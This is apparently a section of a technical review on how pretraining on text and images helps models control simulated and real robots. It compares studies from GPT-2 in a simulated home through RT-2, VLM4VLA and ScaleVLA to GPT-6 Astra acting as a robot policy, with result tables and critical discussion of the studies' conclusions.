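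None of these experiments is evidence that a controller used knowledge about the world from its pretraining text. Hopper's state enters the network as 11 unlabelled numbers, so the model cannot connect them with text about knees or falling. If factual knowledge had produced the gain, pretraining on random symbols should not have matched pretraining on Wikipedia, and GPT-J should have beaten GPT-2. Knowledge from text is more likely to help when the task itself is given in words, as when a robot receives written instructions.

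## Household tasks and robot arms controlled by pretrained models

Unlike the simulated walkers, a program that does household tasks can receive its goal as a sentence, such as "put two apples inside the fridge". *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) tests whether GPT-2 helps a program achieve such goals in VirtualHome, a simulated home.

### GPT-2 in a simulated home

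At each step, GPT-2 receives a single sequence containing the goal, a list of the objects in view with their states and positions, and a record of its past actions, such as "I have put the plate on the kitchen table". An added output layer then picks the next action from those possible at that step. Li and colleagues trained the whole network to copy 20,000 demonstrations from a planning program that knew the simulator's rules.

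The goals in the hardest test combined familiar things in new ways. For example, the training goals included plates and fridges, but never a plate inside a fridge. On these new combinations, Li and colleagues report a gain of 43.6%, apparently in percentage points, over systems without a language model. Those systems were simpler networks, however, so the gain combines the effects of text and the transformer architecture. The next table separates these effects.

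| Version | Familiar kinds of task (%) | New combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all weights trained further | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Same network, trained from random weights | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 with frozen weights | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2, with each kind of input averaged into one list of numbers | 74.0 | 2.0 |

Pretraining on text accounted for 11.2 points, about a quarter of the reported gain. It made no clear difference on familiar kinds of tasks. Most of the ability to combine goals came from processing the input as a sequence, which a transformer does with or without pretraining.

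Li and colleagues tested whether the input has to be in natural language. In one version, they replaced every token with another random one, so that the goal of putting a fork on the table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". In another, they replaced words with numbers and trained new embeddings for them. With 500 demonstrations, ordinary English scored 22.2%, about four points higher than either substitute. With 20,000, all three versions scored between 57.8% and 58.8%.

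Word meanings therefore helped GPT-2 at most slightly when demonstrations were scarce. But knowledge about the world, such as that people keep apples in fridges, hardly helps on this test, because each goal specifies exactly which object belongs where.

### Robot movements written as tokens

To follow a command such as "put strawberry into the correct bowl", a robot has to work out that a strawberry belongs with the other fruit. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind built RT-2, a robot controller that could follow such commands. They started from two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, and introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for the result.

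RT-2 writes the robot's movements as text. Eight numbers describe one movement of the arm: three for the change in position, three for rotation, one for how far the gripper opens and one that signals the end of the task. RT-2 divides the range of each continuous number into 256 steps, so a movement becomes a string such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The pretrained model PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it needed no new ones. In training, the model receives a camera image from a robot recording and the question of what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and it learns to answer with the numbers for the recorded movement.

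The recordings came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed these recordings with the web data from the models' earlier training. Models trained on this mixture performed better in new situations than models fine-tuned on robot recordings alone. The researchers attribute this to less forgetting.

RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same recordings, on the kinds of instruction those recordings contained. It succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on commands that relied on ideas absent from the recordings, such as "move apple to 3", "push coke can on top of heart" and "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" (move the apple to the green cup).

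These commands mostly test concepts, such as numerals, symbols and colors, and hardly test facts about particular things. The version built on PaLM-E did better on commands that involve arithmetic than the larger version built on PaLI-X. Brohan and colleagues attribute this to the mix of training data, since PaLI-X had learned mostly from visual data. Training on text may therefore have helped with arithmetic.

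RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data. It could place an apple on a numeral because the robot recordings in its training data already included picking up and placing objects. Brohan and colleagues expected concepts, but not movements, to transfer from the web, and their results matched this expectation.

RT-2 had far more parameters than RT-1, but size alone doesn't explain its advantage, because a five-billion-parameter version trained from scratch on robot data performed very poorly. Training from scratch removed everything the model had learned from the web, including what it had learned from images. Developers usually build robot controllers on models pretrained on images as well as text, so the benefits of pretraining can't be credited to text alone.

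### Which parts of the backbone matter

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, compared vision-language models more systematically by turning each one into a robot controller in the same simple way. One extra token follows the camera image and the instruction, and a small network converts that token's final representation into a short series of movements. The new parts make up less than 1% of the weights. The researchers trained the whole model on robot demonstrations, except where they deliberately froze parts of it.

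The three tests, Calvin, SimplerEnv and Libero, all run in simulation. In Calvin, the robot attempts five tasks in a row in a scene whose colors differ from those in training, and the score is the average number completed. In SimplerEnv, a controller trained on recordings of a real robot attempts four tasks, such as picking up a spoon. Libero has ten long tasks. Each cell in the next table gives the Calvin score first and the SimplerEnv success rate second.

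| Version | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | PaliGemma, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, all weights trained further | 3.856 / 48.0% | 4.057 / 46.8% | 3.506 / 55.3% |
| Word embeddings frozen | 3.849 / 46.9% | 3.874 / 49.0% | 3.485 / 52.3% |
| Image encoder frozen | 2.855 / 24.0% | 2.823 / 25.5% | 0.495 / 13.3% |
| Everything trained from random weights | 1.381 / 15.8% | 1.769 / 18.2% | 1.129 / 14.5% |

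Without pretraining, all three models did much worse on both tests. Some of this may be due to the difficulty of training billions of random weights on limited robot data, especially as Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings as for the pretrained models. Still, the drop from 3.9 completed tasks to 1.4 leaves little doubt that pretraining helps.

With the image encoder frozen, the Qwen models completed about one fewer task out of five. PaliGemma completed about three fewer and did worse than a network trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder is the main bottleneck and the language part is less critical. But their evidence on the language part is thin, because they froze only the word embeddings and let the transformer body keep learning. Most of what a model learns from text is probably in the body. Robot instructions also use few different words,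 so there is little to gain from adjusting the embeddings.

The encoder evidently needed more training because it lacked information that matters for movement, not only because simulated pictures look unlike photographs. Describing a cup in words, for example, doesn't require knowing exactly where its rim is. To test this, the researchers first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict robot movements from real camera images, then froze its image encoder while they built the controller. With real pictures in both cases, the controller scored 45.7% on SimplerEnv if the encoder had taken part in the earlier training and 28.0% if it had not.

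### Question-answering scores and control

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether better general models make better controllers. They compared the control scores of nine backbones with their scores on general tests of visual question answering. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model at 1.7 billion parameters, came first on SimplerEnv and second on Libero.

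The negative correlations are weak evidence that the relationship is negative rather than absent. SimplerEnv has only 96 trials per model, so each score has a standard error of about five points, and all nine models scored between 45% and 60%. Kosmos-2 leads because it stacked cubes successfully in about seven of 24 trials, while most of the other models never did. The general scores are also only roughly comparable, since Zhang and colleagues had to use different tests for different model families and lowered some scores.

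A second experiment supports the same conclusion more directly. The researchers gave two Qwen models extra training on skills that should help a robot, such as pointing at objects, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. The models improved at these skills, in one case by 60% on the matching test. But none of the seven retrained models beat its original on Calvin, though the losses were small, from 0.01 to 0.18 of a completed task.

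### A frozen backbone with 552 billion parameters

Ten months later, in *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported that a much larger backbone makes a better controller. They froze every weight of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters, and trained only the part that produces actions, a 32-layer transformer initialized with random weights.

The action part learns to turn noise into movement. For a demonstrated series of movements $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$, training forms a mixture

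$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The action part receives the mixture, the position of the robot and the backbone's representation of the images and instruction. It learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When it controls a robot, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in four steps. The backbone runs only once for each series of movements, so even the largest model responded in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.1 for one with two billion parameters.

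The gains were clearest when there were few demonstrations. The next table gives success rates on two sets of simulated tasks from Libero. The first set tests whether the robot understands the goal, and the second is the ten long tasks that Zhang and colleagues also used. The smaller backbone is Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2.

| Demonstrations per task | Goals: 2 billion | Goals: 552 billion | Long tasks: 2 billion | Long tasks: 552 billion |
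|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4 | 77.4 | 24.0 | 62.2 |
| 10 | 55.0 | 87.8 | 56.0 | 75.0 |
| 25 | 85.2 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 84.6 |
| 50 | 85.6 | 95.4 | 82.4 | 86.8 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the large backbone with 10 demonstrations per task (87.8%) beat the small one with 50 (85.6%) on the first set, though not on the long tasks. Every score in the table comes from 5,000 training steps, which is too few for the small model. With five demonstrations, training for 40,000 steps instead raised the small model's score on the first set from 39.4% to 69.6%, while the large model stayed at about 77% however long it trained. The large model's lead shrank from 38 points to about eight, so much of its advantage is faster learning.

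They also changed the objects or surroundings in Libero scenes without retraining. The table shows the average success rate on these altered scenes, the ordinary Libero score, and the score in unfamiliar simulated kitchens after 100 demonstrations per task.

| Backbone | Ordinary scenes (%) | Altered scenes (%) | New kitchens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2 | 29.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6 | 22.8 | 43.3 |
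| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7 | 23.3 | 42.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7 | 31.3 | 45.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0 | 30.1 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1 | 45.1 | 54.9 |

The 552-billion-parameter model did best on the altered scenes, with 45.1% against at most 31.3% for the others. The smaller models showed no steady trend with size. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did worse on altered scenes than the one with two billion, and in the new kitchens size made almost no difference up to 32 billion.

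### Where the two studies conflict

Zhang and colleagues found that freezing the image encoder ruins a controller and that a backbone's general ability hardly predicts how well it controls a robot. Yu and colleagues froze the entire backbone and found that the most capable one worked best. Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in the part of the model that produces actions. In the first study, this is a small network that can do little more than read off what the backbone provides, so the backbone itself has to learn to represent movement. In the second, it has dozens of trainable layers that can extract and recombine whatever the frozen backbone represents.

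Both studies tested the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on the ten long Libero tasks. It scored 55.8% when Zhang and colleagues trained all of its weights, and 77.8% when Yu and colleagues froze its weights and used a larger action part. This 22-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst backbones within either study. Information about the robot's own position, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out, could also explain part of the difference. In their comparison, an existing controller that received this information scored 70.9% on Libero, while their own controller scored 45.0% with the same backbone.

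The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, larger models did not reliably give better control among backbones of up to about 30 billion parameters. The evidence that scale helps therefore comes from a single model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also has a different developer, had different training data and divides each picture into more tokens. Yu and colleagues also trained each controller only once, so some of the gaps between backbones may be due to chance.

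They had no control with random weights in the frozen backbone either. In earlier experiments with frozen GPT-2, random weights gave much of the benefit on images, and here the action part is large enough to learn a lot by itself. Without that control, the scores show that one pretrained backbone is better than another, but not how much pretraining contributes.

In a test that raises a further doubt about scale, a real robot with two arms had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a power strip. The model with 552 billion parameters succeeded in nine of ten trials and the one with two billion in four. But a backbone of a few billion parameters that had trained on large amounts of robot data succeeded in eight. With the charger or power strip moved to unfamiliar positions, the three succeeded in eight, five and seven of 15 trials, respectively. Training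 on robot data may therefore substitute for most of the extra size, but there were too few trials to be sure.

### General models that control robots directly

In the autumn of 2026, several groups used GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model that works with text and images, to control a robot without changing the model's weights. Astra receives camera images and the robot's position, writes the next movement as numbers, and gets new images after the robot has moved.

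*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a report by the robotics company Galbot, compares this approach with π0.5, a controller trained on robot data. It also tests a combination in which π0.5 proposes movements and Astra accepts or corrects them. The first two rows show success rates, and the third shows a score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress.

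| Simulated tasks | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab (mostly picking up and placing, one arm) | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| RoboDojo (two arms, longer or more delicate tasks) | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Ten tasks with robot hands | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |

Astra did far better than the trained controllers on tasks that consist of understanding an instruction and moving an object. In a RoboDojo task where the robot sorts objects by a spoken or written rule, Astra scored 60 out of 100, while five trained controllers scored 2 or less. But it scored zero at repeating a demonstrated sorting sequence, and it controlled robot hands poorly. Astra combined with a trained controller did best on the harder tasks, although Astra changed only about one movement in seven on RoboDojo. In these tests, knowing what to do seems separable from knowing how to move, and robot data mainly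 teaches how to move.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, measured this difference on 164 tasks from five test collections. Astra succeeded in 73% of trials on tasks that depend on understanding and in 36% on tasks that depend on precision. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because nearly half of the precision trials used a humanoid robot with hands, on which Astra did badly at everything. In the four collections that contain both kinds of task, the gap ranges from 14 to 29 percentage points. In a new test with simple instructions that required exact angles and combined turns, Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials.

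These scores depend heavily on how much help and time the model gets. Zhou and colleagues put demonstrations in the prompt for their main results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let Astra study the training demonstrations beforehand and write itself notes and small programs, which raised its success rate on one set of humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. With these notes and ten times the usual limit on movements, Astra scored 81.9% on RoboDojo, about three times its score under the usual limit, because it could detect a failed grasp and try again.

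The same researchers tested Astra on real robots without giving it any demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. It could still find movements that nobody had shown it. When its gripper blocked the camera's view of a vase, Astra moved the robot's other arm to look at the opening, then put the flower in. This is an advance over RT-2, which could only reuse movements from its recordings, but it depends on slow reasoning between movements. Controlling 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 responses of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total.

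The researchers could not vary Astra's training, so they could not measure how much of its skill comes from text, from images or from robot data it may have seen. A few comparisons suggest that it uses information more easily as text. In delicate tasks such as inserting a plug, Zhou and colleagues added readings from touch sensors. Success rose from 14% to 30% when the readings came as images, and to 50% when they came as written force values. In another experiment, a written list of steps raised success from 64% to 78%, while frames from a video of the same task didn't help.

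The form of the output also affects success. On RoboDojo, Astra succeeded in 18.1% of trials when it gave directions and distances for the gripper and 9.7% when it set the angle of each joint. People often describe movements as directions and distances but rarely as joint angles.

A model that scores well on general tests may still control a robot poorly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, let different vision-language models practise 18 manipulation tasks with a fixed number of attempts. Models with similar average scores on public tests differed widely in how well they performed at first and how much they learned from failure.
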